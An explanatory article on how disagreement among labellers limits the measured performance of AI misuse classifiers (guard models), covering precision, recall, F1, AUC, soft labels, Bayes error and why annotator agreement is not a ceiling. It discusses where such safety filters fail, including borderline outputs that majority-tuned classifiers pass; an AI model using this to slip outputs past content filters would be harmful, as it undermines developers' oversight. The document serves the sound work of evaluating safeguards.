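# Disagreement over harmful-content labels as a limit on misuse classifiers, and how evaluations should report it

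## What a misuse classifier is scored against

A misuse classifier is a model that reads a prompt, an output or both and decides whether the text falls in a harmful category, such as weapons instructions or help with hacking. Developers of AI products run one alongside the main model. They also call it a guard model, or an output filter if it screens the main model's output. To measure how well a classifier works, they compare its decisions with labels that people or other models have given to a set of test items. Labellers mostly agree on clear cases, but reasonable labellers often disagree on borderline ones, even under the same instructions. This disagreement affects how high a classifier can score and what a high score means.

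### From a score to a decision

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (Artificial Analysis) describes two places where a classifier can run. An input guard checks the user's prompt before the main model processes it, so the model doesn't answer requests that the product will block anyway. An output guard checks the reply and catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

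Many classifiers give each item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag every item at or above a threshold the developer picks. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. Anthropic made this trade-off openly with the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model. It set the boundary so that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass, and accepted that many benign requests would fall inside this "safety margin".

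Recent reports compare mostly the same guard models. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor for running language models, compares its own guard with Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard on 21 public test sets. Artificial Analysis also covers NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. Recurring test sets include WildGuardTest, ToxicChat, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests for prompts, and BeaverTails and SafeRLHF for responses.

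### The scores

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 outputs, and labellers have called 100 of them harmful. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual measures follow from these counts:

- Prevalence (θ) is the share of items labelled harmful: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
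- Precision is the share of flagged items that are labelled harmful: 80 of 120, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of items labelled harmful that the classifier flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of items labelled harmless that the classifier flags: 40 of 900, or 4.4%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.73. It stays low if either of the two is low.

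Calculating AUC requires the classifier's scores as well as the counts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it measures how well the classifier ranks items and does not depend on a threshold.

The list omits plain accuracy because it can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. The classifier in the table is right on 94% of items, but a classifier that never flags anything would be right on 90%. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Chinese, prefers F1 for this reason.

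F1 also has a weakness, because precision depends on prevalence. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same but only 1% of outputs are harmful, the classifier flags 80 harmful outputs and about 440 harmless ones among 10,000, and precision drops from 67% to 15%. Prevalence varies widely across public test sets. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists 810 harmful prompts among 1,756 in WildGuardTest (46%) and 362 among 2,853 in ToxicChat (13%). Artificial Analysis ran a larger ToxicChat test set of 5,083 prompts, roughly 7% of them toxic. The versions of SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench that *WildGuard* uses for prompts contain no harmless items, so every flag is correct by construction and a program that flagged everything would get a perfect F1.

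A classifier's score also depends on its threshold, since it can rank items well and still separate them at the wrong point for a particular set of labels. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard had the best average area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of ranking, among the guard models it compared. But on the prompts of ToxicChat and the OpenAI Moderation set, Qwen3Guard had a lower F1 than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard.

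The right place to draw the line between safe and unsafe depends on the labels. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 91.4 on the Aegis prompts in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. Since the model and the items were the same in both modes, the most likely explanation is that the people who labelled Aegis marked borderline prompts as harmful and those who labelled ToxicChat did not. The headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test set, which a product can't do on live traffic because it has no labels to show which mode is better.

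### One borderline output, from guideline to score

The label process is everything that determines an item's label: who labels it, what guideline they follow, what context they see, which categories they can choose from, and how their votes are combined.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request to scan a private codebase for the "OWASP Top 10", a standard list of common security flaws in web applications. The request could come from a developer testing their own product or from an intruder preparing a break-in. Suppose a model complies, and its output names two weak points in the code, explains what an attacker could do with each, and suggests repairs. It is unclear whether this output is harmful.

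Labels depend partly on the guideline that labellers are given. Rao and colleagues gave their labellers a list of harmful content, such as fraud and illegal activities, and asked them to use common sense for anything it did not cover and to judge the response without regard to the user's query. Linder and colleagues had security experts ignore stated intent and grade requests on five scales. On the scale for contribution to an attack, the scanning request ranks as "minimal", because the reply would help an attacker find flaws but would contain no code to exploit them. The experts disagreed only slightly on that scale, which suggests that asking a narrower question can reduce disagreement among labellers.

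Anthropic sorts cybersecurity uses into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk dual use, and the company expects to allow many such requests. Finding flaws that other widely available models would miss is high-risk dual use, and the company aims to block it. The label for a vulnerability scan therefore depends on what other models can do, which a labeller can't determine from the text alone.

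Rao and colleagues recruited the labellers for WildGuardTest through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, and admitted only people who agreed with the researchers on at least 80% of a screening task. The pool was therefore already closer to the researchers' view than the general public is. Three people labelled each item independently, and each could answer "unsure". They could disagree without misreading the guideline if, for example, one pictured the developer and called the scan output harmless while the other two pictured the intruder and called it harmful.

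Rao and colleagues labelled an item "harmful" if a majority of labellers voted that way. They removed items from the test set if no two labellers agreed, as when one said harmful, one harmless and one unsure. Finally, they ran GPT-4 over the set and inspected by hand the items where its answer differed from the chosen label. This kind of second review, which settles or overturns a disputed label, is called adjudication.

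The majority vote produces the reference label, which the classifier has to match. The label doesn't record the split, so a two-to-one vote looks the same as a unanimous one. If a classifier gives the scan output a score of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5, the evaluation records one false negative, just as it would for a missed set of bomb instructions.

Other teams discard the disagreement at other stages. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, let labellers mark ambiguous items "Needs Caution", a category that a product can either block or allow, but then reduced the human labels to a binary majority vote. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) used three models as labellers. For training, it took about 4,900 items on which they had split two to one and treated the majority's verdict as correct and the minority's as incorrect. Replacing people with models does not remove the disagreement.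 In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of model labellers conflicted on 10–20% of BeaverTails items.

Some recent datasets keep more information about how the votes split. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) replaces the binary vote of three judge models with a five-level scale, and only a unanimous verdict puts an item at either end. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents act under risk, stores the individual votes separately from the final label. However, it dropped eight samples because the scenario was ambiguous or more than one label was defensible. Dropping them is reasonable for a clean test, but live traffic contains such cases, and the score doesn't cover them.

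*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI on its own guard model, shows how much a classifier's score depends on the reference labels. The developers reviewed 1,420 apparent failures against their own written policy and judged 51.5% of them to be mistakes in the test sets, such as a "harmful" label on "Tell me a joke about men". Correcting those labels raised the smaller model's F1 from 0.909 to 0.953 without changing any of its predictions. Many of the corrections look sensible, but the developers reviewed only items on which the model and the label disagreed. The corrections could therefore only help the model, and items on which both were wrong stayed as they were.

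### Soft labels, contested items and agreement

Dataset builders have traditionally assumed that every item has one correct label and that disagreement is noise to be removed by majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of labels for sexism in Arabic, describes how researchers came to doubt this. When people judged whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement persisted as researchers collected more ratings, which random mistakes alone would not explain.

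The alternative is to describe an item by its soft label, written η, which is the probability that a labeller drawn from the stated pool would call it harmful. Bomb instructions might have a soft label of 0.99 and a cake recipe 0.01. An item is contested if its soft label is well away from both 0 and 1. The soft label depends on the pool as well as the item, so security professionals and parents of teenagers may well give the scan output different values.

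*Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on soft labels. Volunteers rated each Polish text seven or eight times on average, and the classifier learned to predict the share of them who put the text in a given category. To compute F1, precision and recall, the team converted these shares to yes-or-no labels, counting a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of raters had put it there. However, they counted the classifier's prediction as positive from 0.5. If 55% of raters called a text hateful, a classifier that predicted exactly 0.55 would match the raters but be scored as a false positive.

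Annotator agreement describes a whole set of items instead of a single one. The raw rate is how often two labellers give the same item the same label. It flatters labellers when one label is common, because two people who both answer "harmless" nearly every time will agree nearly every time, even if they never read the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

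Chance agreement is the rate at which the two labellers would match if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is used for more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that can also be used when some ratings are missing.

In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose between "warn" and "review" on 5,748 items and agreed on 90.99% of them, with a kappa of 0.817. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 51%, since the annotators used the two labels almost equally often. If each had used one of the labels only 5% of the time, chance agreement would have been 90.5%, and the same raw agreement rate would have given a kappa of roughly 0.05. A reader told that "labellers agreed on 91% of items" therefore also needs to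 know how common each label was.

Wróbel and colleagues decline to report any measure of agreement between labellers because, they argue, it assumes a single correct label. The formula only compares labellers with one another, so it doesn't require one. Readers make that assumption when they take low agreement as proof of careless work.

### What "error" can mean on a split item

Suppose the scan output has a soft label of 0.6, meaning that 60% of labellers call it harmful. If one randomly drawn labeller supplies the reference label, a classifier that flags the output has a 40% chance of being marked wrong, and a classifier that passes it has a 60% chance. If the majority vote of three randomly drawn labellers supplies it instead, the probability of the label "harmful" is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 0.65, so flagging the output would still be marked wrong about 35% of the time. A better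 classifier cannot reduce this error, because it depends on which labellers were drawn. The lowest error rate any classifier can reach over a whole set of items is called the Bayes error.

"Error" could also mean that the classifier was wrong about the danger. If an intruder sent the request, passing the output helped a break-in, however the labellers voted. If the code's owner sent it, blocking the output left the flaws in place. Nobody can tell from the 60 to 40 split which of them sent it. A classifier that also had the account's history might assess the danger correctly and still not match the label, so a limit on predicting labels is not necessarily a limit on detecting misuse.

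## The Bayes error and what it limits

### The best guess on each item

Suppose an item has soft label η and its reference label comes from one labeller drawn at random from the pool. A classifier that flags the item disagrees with the label with probability 1 − η, and one that passes it disagrees with probability η. The better choice therefore disagrees with probability min(η, 1 − η), which is 0.4 for the scan output with a soft label of 0.6.

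The decision on one item doesn't restrict the decision on any other, so the best possible classifier makes the better choice every time. Its error rate is the average of those smaller probabilities:

Err* = E[min(η, 1 − η)]

E[…] means the average over the distribution of items, and Err* is the Bayes error. *Is the performance of my deep network too good to be true?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) notes that this formula gives the limit without involving a classifier. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) credits the formula to a 1968 paper by Cover. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves a more general version, in which a miss and a false alarm can have different losses. Its proof likewise minimises the expected loss separately for each input.

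A larger model or more training data cannot reduce the error below this limit, because the formula already uses the exact value of η for every item. Making decisions at random doesn't help either. A classifier that flags an item with probability q is wrong with probability q(1 − η) + (1 − q)η. This is a weighted average of 1 − η, the probability of error if it always flags the item, and η, the probability of error if it never does, so it is never below the smaller of the two.

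The limit holds on average, and only for labels from the same process. If 50 items have a soft label of 0.5, the best classifier gets 25 of them wrong on average, but the number varies between rounds of labelling with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a classifier might get only 20 wrong by chance. Producing labels in a different way, such as by majority vote, changes the probability that each item is labelled "harmful", and so changes the limit.

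### Precision and recall as a pair

Accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, so no classifier's expected accuracy can exceed 1 − Err*. Disagreement also limits which combinations of precision and recall a classifier can reach, but it doesn't limit either one alone. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1, and one that flags only items every labeller calls "harmful" has a precision of 1, however few it flags.

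To find those combinations, count true positives using soft labels. A flagged item with a soft label of 0.3 contributes 0.3 of a true positive on average and 0.7 of a false positive. The probability that an item is both flagged and labelled harmful equals the average of η over all items, with unflagged items counted as zero. *Weighting-Based Strategies for Classification* (2026) derives this for decision trees, and the same algebra works for any classifier. Dividing by the share of items flagged gives precision, and dividing by the prevalence θ gives recall. For a classifier that flags every item with a soft label of at least t:

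precision(t) = E[η | η ≥ t]

recall(t) = E[η · 1(η ≥ t)] / θ

The term 1(η ≥ t) equals 1 for flagged items and 0 for the rest, so precision is the average soft label of the flagged items. Lowering t adds items with lower soft labels than any already flagged, so recall rises and precision falls.

No other way of choosing items does better. Suppose a classifier flags 100 items, one of which has a soft label of 0.3, and passes an item with a soft label of 0.5. Swapping the two adds 0.2 to the expected number of true positives and leaves the number of flags at 100, so precision and recall both rise. Swaps like this are possible until the flagged items are the 100 with the highest soft labels. Tasche (2018), in *A plug-in approach to maximising precision at the top*, proves that for any fixed share of items flagged, thresholding η maximises both precision and recall.

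The Neyman–Pearson lemma leads to the same rule. By this lemma, the classifier with the highest recall for a chosen bound on the false positive rate thresholds the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the text is among harmful items than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals [η / (1 − η)] × [(1 − θ) / θ]. It rises with η, so a threshold on the ratio flags the same items as the matching threshold on η.

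*Patterns, predictions, and actions* proves this by contradiction. For any threshold on the ratio, some pair of losses for misses and false alarms makes thresholding there the rule with the lowest expected loss. A rule with higher recall and no more false positives would have an even lower expected loss, which is impossible.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) states that no decision rule can reach a point above the ROC curve produced by thresholding η. The same holds for the curve of precision against recall, because at a given recall the rule with the fewest false positives has the highest precision. Real classifiers don't have access to η and usually fall below these curves. A classifier that ranks items in the same order as η would reach them, even if its scores are wrong as probabilities.

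### A set of 1,000 outputs

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 outputs. Of these, 900 are clearly harmless (η = 0), 50 are clearly harmful (η = 1), and 50 split the labellers evenly (η = 0.5). On average, labellers will call the 50 clearly harmful outputs and half of the contested ones harmful, which makes 75 in total and a prevalence of 7.5%.

The best classifier identifies every clear case and can only guess on the contested ones, so the Bayes error is 50 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 2.5%, and the best accuracy is 97.5%. The table gives the expected results of four policies. The first three lie on the best attainable curve.

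| | Flag clear harm only | Also flag half the contested items | Also flag all contested items | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 75 | 100 | 1,000 |
| True positives | 50 | 62.5 | 75 | 75 |
| False positives | 0 | 12.5 | 25 | 925 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.833 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Recall | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.14 |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 7.5% |

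The first three policies have the same accuracy, with 25 errors each, but would behave very differently in a product. Passing the contested items misses a third of everything labelled harmful, while flagging them makes a quarter of all flags false alarms. At a precision of 0.95, no classifier can be expected to exceed a recall of about 0.70, and at a recall of 0.95, none can be expected to exceed a precision of about 0.77.

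*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses the same kind of counting to predict a classifier's F1 on unlabelled objects. It adds up the predicted probabilities above the threshold to estimate true positives and those below it to estimate false negatives. The method needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about 30% of the objects given a probability of 0.3 should belong to the class.

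The example optimistically treats 900 outputs as perfectly clear. If one labeller in a hundred would instead call each of them harmful, as with the cake recipe whose soft label is 0.01, these outputs would receive nine harmful labels on average, and no classifier could predict which ones would get them. Flagging only the other 100 outputs would then give a recall of 0.89 instead of 1, and the best F1 would fall from 0.857 to 0.815. Reaching a recall of 1 would require flagging all 1,000 outputs.

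### The best balanced error rate and AUC

Accuracy is a poor guide when harmful items are rare, so researchers often use the balanced error rate (BER) and AUC instead. BER is the average of the false positive rate and the share of harmful items missed. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) derives the best possible value of each measure from soft labels.

For the balanced error rate, the formula is:

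BER* = ½ E[min(η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ))]

The reasoning is the same as for the Bayes error, except that each kind of mistake is divided by the size of its class. Passing an item adds η/θ to the expected error, and flagging it adds (1 − η)/(1 − θ). These are equal when the soft label η equals the prevalence θ, so the best rule flags every item with η ≥ θ. In the 1,000-output set, that threshold is 0.075. The best classifier therefore flags all the contested items, misses no harmful ones, and has a false positive rate of 25 in 925, or 2.7%. Its balanced error rate is half of that, 1.35%.

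AUC compares pairs of items. Draw two at random, with soft labels η and η′. The chance that labellers call the first harmful and the second harmless is η(1 − η′), and the chance of the reverse is η′(1 − η). The best ranking puts the item with the higher soft label on top and is wrong with the smaller of these two probabilities. Two random items have opposite labels with probability 2θ(1 − θ), so the best AUC is:

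AUC* = 1 − E[min(η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η))] / (2θ(1 − θ))

In the example, the best ranking can misorder a pair only when both items are contested. That happens for 0.25% of pairs (0.05 × 0.05), and the minimum is then 0.25, so the average over all pairs is 0.000625. Dividing by 2 × 0.075 × 0.925 gives 0.0045, so the best AUC is 0.9955.

With these labels, even the best classifier must either miss a third of the harmful items or accept one false alarm in every four flags. A reader who saw only an accuracy of 97.5%, a balanced error rate of 1.35% and an AUC of 0.9955 would probably conclude that the labels were almost perfectly predictable. The AUC is high because most of the pairs it compares contain a clearly harmless output, which the best classifier always ranks correctly. It therefore barely reflects the difficulty of ranking the outputs near the top, where the product's flagging decisions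 are made.

Two classifiers can also have the same AUC and perform very differently at the threshold a developer would use. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* plots two ROC curves with equal areas. At a false positive rate of 10%, one reaches a recall of 80% and the other 50%.

Wróbel and colleagues report both AUC and F1 for their Polish safety classifier, by category. These are the figures for the larger version on 4,590 test texts:

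| Category | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.993 | 0.915 |
| Self-harm | 0.992 | 0.879 |
| Vulgarity | 0.977 | 0.750 |
| Crime | 0.971 | 0.716 |
| Hate | 0.934 | 0.667 |

The crime category has an AUC of 0.971 but an F1 of 0.716. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that hate scores worst because judgements of it are subjective, and that crime's score is lowered by its small share of the training data (4.5%). The scores alone can't confirm either explanation, because a classifier well short of its limit can show the same gap between AUC and F1 as one that has reached it.

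### The best F1

F1 is harder to analyse than the other measures because it isn't an average over single items or pairs, so Ushio and colleagues leave its best value to future work. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) nevertheless proves that the best threshold follows a simple rule.

F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of the number of items flagged and the number labelled harmful. Flagging one more item with soft label s adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. To maximise F1, a classifier should therefore flag items from the highest soft label down and stop when s falls to half the F1 it has reached. This makes the best threshold half the best F1. In the example, the best F1 is 0.857, so the threshold is 0.43 and the classifier should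 flag the contested items, which have a soft label of 0.5.

Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5. A classifier with calibrated scores and a default threshold of 0.5 may therefore flag too few items to reach its best F1. Under this rule, whether to flag an item also depends on the rest of the test set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, an item with a probability of 0.1 should be flagged if that is the highest probability in the set. In a large set where every other item has a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same item should not be flagged.

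A classifier that learns nothing from the text gets its best F1 by flagging everything, which gives 2θ / (1 + θ), where θ is the share of prompts labeled harmful. Using the counts reported for the *WildGuard* comparison, this F1 would be about 0.63 on WildGuardTest prompts and 0.23 on ToxicChat. An F1 of 0.70 is therefore only slightly better than flagging everything on WildGuardTest, but much better on ToxicChat.

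As with precision and recall, achieving the best F1 doesn't require exact probabilities. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks items in the same order as η can achieve the best F1 with a suitable threshold.

The Bayes error and the prevalence are enough to bound F1 from above. False positives and false negatives together make up at least a share Err* of all items, and true positives make up at most θ. Putting both extremes into the formula gives:

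best F1 ≤ 2θ / (2θ + Err*)

In the 1,000-output set this gives 0.15 / 0.175, or 0.857, which is the exact limit. In other sets the true limit can be lower, because a classifier may have to miss some harmful labels to minimize its total errors. Even a small Bayes error can limit F1 substantially when few items are harmful. A Bayes error of 1% allows an F1 of up to 0.99 when 46% of the items are harmful, but no more than 0.80 when 2% are.

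### When clear harm is rare

Now suppose that only 5 of the 1,000 outputs are clearly harmful, 50 are still contested, and 945 are clearly harmless. Prevalence falls to 3%. The Bayes error doesn't change, because it comes entirely from the 50 contested outputs. A third set has 5 contested outputs, 5 clearly harmful ones, and 990 clearly harmless ones.

| | 50 clear, 50 contested | 5 clear, 50 contested | 5 clear, 5 contested |
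|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 7.5% | 3.0% | 0.75% |
| Best accuracy | 97.5% | 97.5% | 99.75% |
| Accuracy if nothing is flagged | 92.5% | 97.0% | 99.25% |
| Best balanced error rate | 1.35% | 1.29% | 0.13% |
| Best AUC | 0.9955 | 0.9893 | 0.9996 |
| Best F1 | 0.857 | 0.706 | 0.857 |
| Best precision at recall 1 | 0.75 | 0.545 | 0.75 |
| Best recall at precision 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

The best possible accuracy is the same on both sets, and the best possible balanced error rate is slightly better on the second, but the best possible F1 drops from 0.857 on the first set to 0.706 on the second. On the second set, a classifier that never raises a false alarm finds only one in six of the items labelled harmful, and a classifier that finds all of them is wrong on almost half of its flags.

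The third set shows that low prevalence alone doesn't lower the limit on F1. The limit depends on the ratio of contested items to clearly harmful ones, which is the same as in the first set. Extra harmless outputs don't change the attainable precision and recall, but they push accuracy and AUC towards 1. The limit on F1 is lower when clear harm is rarer but borderline content is not. This is plausible for a product used mostly by ordinary people, because security students and novelists still send ambiguous requests even when there are few real attackers. How far it holds depends on the product's traffic.

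Researchers disagree about what to conclude from such examples. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on a challenge to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, warns that balanced accuracy can overstate a system's usefulness. When few patients have the disease, even a small false positive rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms. The paper gives the same warning about AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which don't show that burden either. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common complaint that AUC is "optimistic" when positives are rare, since AUC has the same probabilistic meaning at any prevalence. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise argues that AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve differ because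 they measure different things.

These positions are compatible. The AUC of 0.9893 in the second set correctly describes how often a random harmful output scores above a random harmless one. A developer who wants to know what share of flags will be mistaken needs the precision at the chosen threshold, measured on a mix of items that matches real traffic.

Results on Polish text show how much the mix of harmful and harmless examples matters. Wróbel and colleagues ran several guard models on 3,000 randomly chosen user prompts, and precision ranged from 77.65% for the smaller Bielik Guard down to 7.82% for the smallest Llama Guard 3. *Baszta* (2026), a report on another Polish classifier, used one test set that was 43.7% harmful and another that was entirely harmful. It notes that a broad detector that raises many alerts gets good F1 and recall on such sets but single-digit precision on real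 traffic, and that model rankings do not carry over between the two.

Label disagreement can't explain most of the spread in precision, since one model reached almost 78% on the same prompts. That comparison is inexact, because human reviewers judged each model under its own policy. The 78% is also hard to compare with any limit, because a classifier can raise its precision by flagging fewer prompts. Recall would help show whether this happened, but it is unknown because reviewers labelled only prompts that at least one model had flagged.

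### What it costs to fear missed harm

Accuracy weights a missed harm and a false alarm equally, which few developers of misuse classifiers would accept. Let a be the loss from a miss and b the loss from a false alarm. Passing an item then has an expected loss of aη, and flagging it has an expected loss of b(1 − η). Flagging has the lower expected loss when η is above b / (a + b). This is a standard result, which Tasche extends to cases where the developer also limits how many items to flag. The threshold is 0.5 when the two losses are equal and 0.1 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

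At that threshold, the developer deliberately flags items that most labellers consider harmless. Suppose that 50 of the 900 harmless outputs in the first set instead have a soft label of 0.2. Passing them would miss 10 harmful items on average, which the developer counts as equal to 90 false alarms. Flagging them produces only 40 false alarms, so the developer flags them. Precision then falls from 0.75 to 0.57, because 65 of the 150 flags are now false positives. No improvement in the classifier would remove those 65, since it already ranks every item correctly.

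Flagging the extra 50 items lowers F1 from 0.81 to 0.72, even though passing them would have a higher expected loss by the developer's own estimate. A classifier tuned for the best F1 will therefore pass items that a cautious developer would want to stop.

The threshold becomes more extreme when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In one example from *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a correct detection gains 1,000,000 and a false alarm loses 100, so flagging is worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct is about 1 in 10,000 or more. A developer might reason similarly about misuse that could kill many people, and nearly every flag near the threshold would then be a false alarm. The "safety margin" on Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers reflects a milder version of the same choice.

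Two versions of the smaller Bielik Guard show, on real prompts, the trade-off between catching harm and raising false alarms. Version 1.0 flagged too much crime-related text, and version 1.1 corrected this. The published rates imply that version 1.0 flagged 110 of the 3,000 prompts, 74 of them harmful, and version 1.1 flagged 85, 66 of them harmful. The older version therefore caught 8 more harmful prompts and raised 17 more false alarms. On a separate set made up almost entirely of harmful crime-related prompts, the correction lowered recall from 70% to 56%. Wróbel and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to the threshold alone. But AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, fell on that set from 0.974 to 0.959, so the correction also changed how the model ranked prompts.

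Ambiguity also turns up among classifiers' false positives. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a small guard model, finds that the reference labels for a notable portion of the model's false positives are debatable. Some of the prompts marked safe ask about lethal methods, discuss covert poisoning or describe a planned theft. The paper treats these labels as annotation noise and infers that the model's true false positive rate is lower than its score suggests. Some of the labels may well be mistakes, but if labellers would split on such prompts, even a classifier that knew every soft label would produce false positives like these at a low threshold. Relabelling them all as harmful would then replace one side of the disagreement with the other.

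A developer whose flags go to human reviewers may not have enough of them to check every output above the threshold that minimises expected loss. Tasche shows that the best policy is still to flag the items with the highest soft labels, up to the number reviewers can handle. If they can handle 60 of the original 1,000 outputs, they should get the 50 clearly harmful ones and any 10 of the contested ones. Precision is then 0.92 and recall 0.73, and the 40 contested outputs that go unreviewed include, on average, 20 that a labeller would have called harmful.

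## Why annotator agreement is not the ceiling

Researchers often treat the rate at which labellers agree with one another as the highest score a classifier can reach, but Boguslav and Cohen (2017) could not find a source that established this. On this view, if labellers match each other on only 85% of items, a classifier could not match them on more. *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* quotes six papers that make the claim, including one that says average agreement figures "should be seen as upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". None of the papers making the claim cited a source for it, and a professional literature search service could not find one either.

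### One item with a 70–30 split

A classifier can agree with labellers more often than they agree with each other, even on a single output. Suppose 70% of labellers in the pool would call an output harmful (a soft label of 0.7). Two randomly drawn labellers would both call it harmful 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both call it harmless 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree 58% of the time. A classifier that always flags the output would agree with a randomly drawn labeller 70% of the time.

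The classifier does better because it always takes the majority view. Drawing a labeller is like flagging the output at random with probability 0.7, which can't beat always making the likelier choice. Three times in ten, the labeller drawn holds the minority view and will probably disagree with the next person drawn.

For an item with soft label η, two labellers agree with probability η² + (1 − η)², and the best classifier matches a single labeller with probability max(η, 1 − η). The second probability is higher except when η is 0, 0.5 or 1, where the two are equal. The gap is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when η is 0.25 or 0.75.

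### What majority voting changes

The classifier's advantage grows if several labellers vote on the reference label. At a soft label of 0.7, the majority of five labellers calls the output harmful with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵, or 83.7%. A classifier that always flags the output therefore matches the reference label 83.7% of the time.

| Soft label | Two labellers agree | Best match with one labeller | Best match with majority of three | Best match with majority of five |
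|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Voting doesn't help at a soft label of 0.5, because the majority is then as unpredictable as a single vote. Just above 0.5, it takes many votes to make the majority predictable. At 0.55, a majority vote among 101 labellers still gives the less likely label about 16% of the time.

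In the earlier set of 1,000 outputs, 50 had a soft label of 0.5, so the Bayes error stays at 2.5% for any odd number of labellers voting on each item. If those 50 had a soft label of 0.7 instead, the Bayes error would be 1.5% with one labeller per item and 0.8% with five.

Voting lowers the limit by changing what the classifier has to predict, but the labellers disagree as much as before. Voting also removes minority concerns from the labels. If one labeller in five would call an output harmful, a majority of five does so only 5.8% of the time. A cautious developer with the threshold of 0.1 from the earlier example would flag this output when using single labels to define harm, but pass it when using majority labels. If the one in five are the labellers who recognise an attack technique, a classifier tuned to majority labels will let the output through with almost no loss in its score.

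### Real systems and simulations

Boguslav and Cohen also searched for published systems that had scored higher than the agreement between their labellers. Six of about 100 candidate papers qualified, covering 20 systems. The median agreement was 0.75, and the median system score, usually F1, was 0.836. The tasks included recognising medical terms in clinical notes, finding heart attacks in health records and detecting deception in real trials.

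These cases show that systems can exceed agreement, but not how often they do, because the search was only for cases where they did. Some of the comparisons are also loose because they compare a system's F1 with the labellers' kappa. The two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as when labellers mark phrases in a long text, but they can differ for yes-or-no labels. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results aren't noise because agreement and system scores correlate strongly (0.81) across the 20 systems. That argument is weak, because keeping only systems that scored above agreement would produce some correlation by itself.

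Simulations avoid these problems. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two annotators who labelled each item at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number describing the item. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on the combined labels predicted the test labels. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16.

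Both labels were equally common in this simulation, so those kappas correspond to raw match rates of about 67.5% and 58%. The Bayes error is 32.5%, so the model was about as accurate as any classifier could be, and more than nine points above the supposed ceiling. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one person who labels the same items twice.

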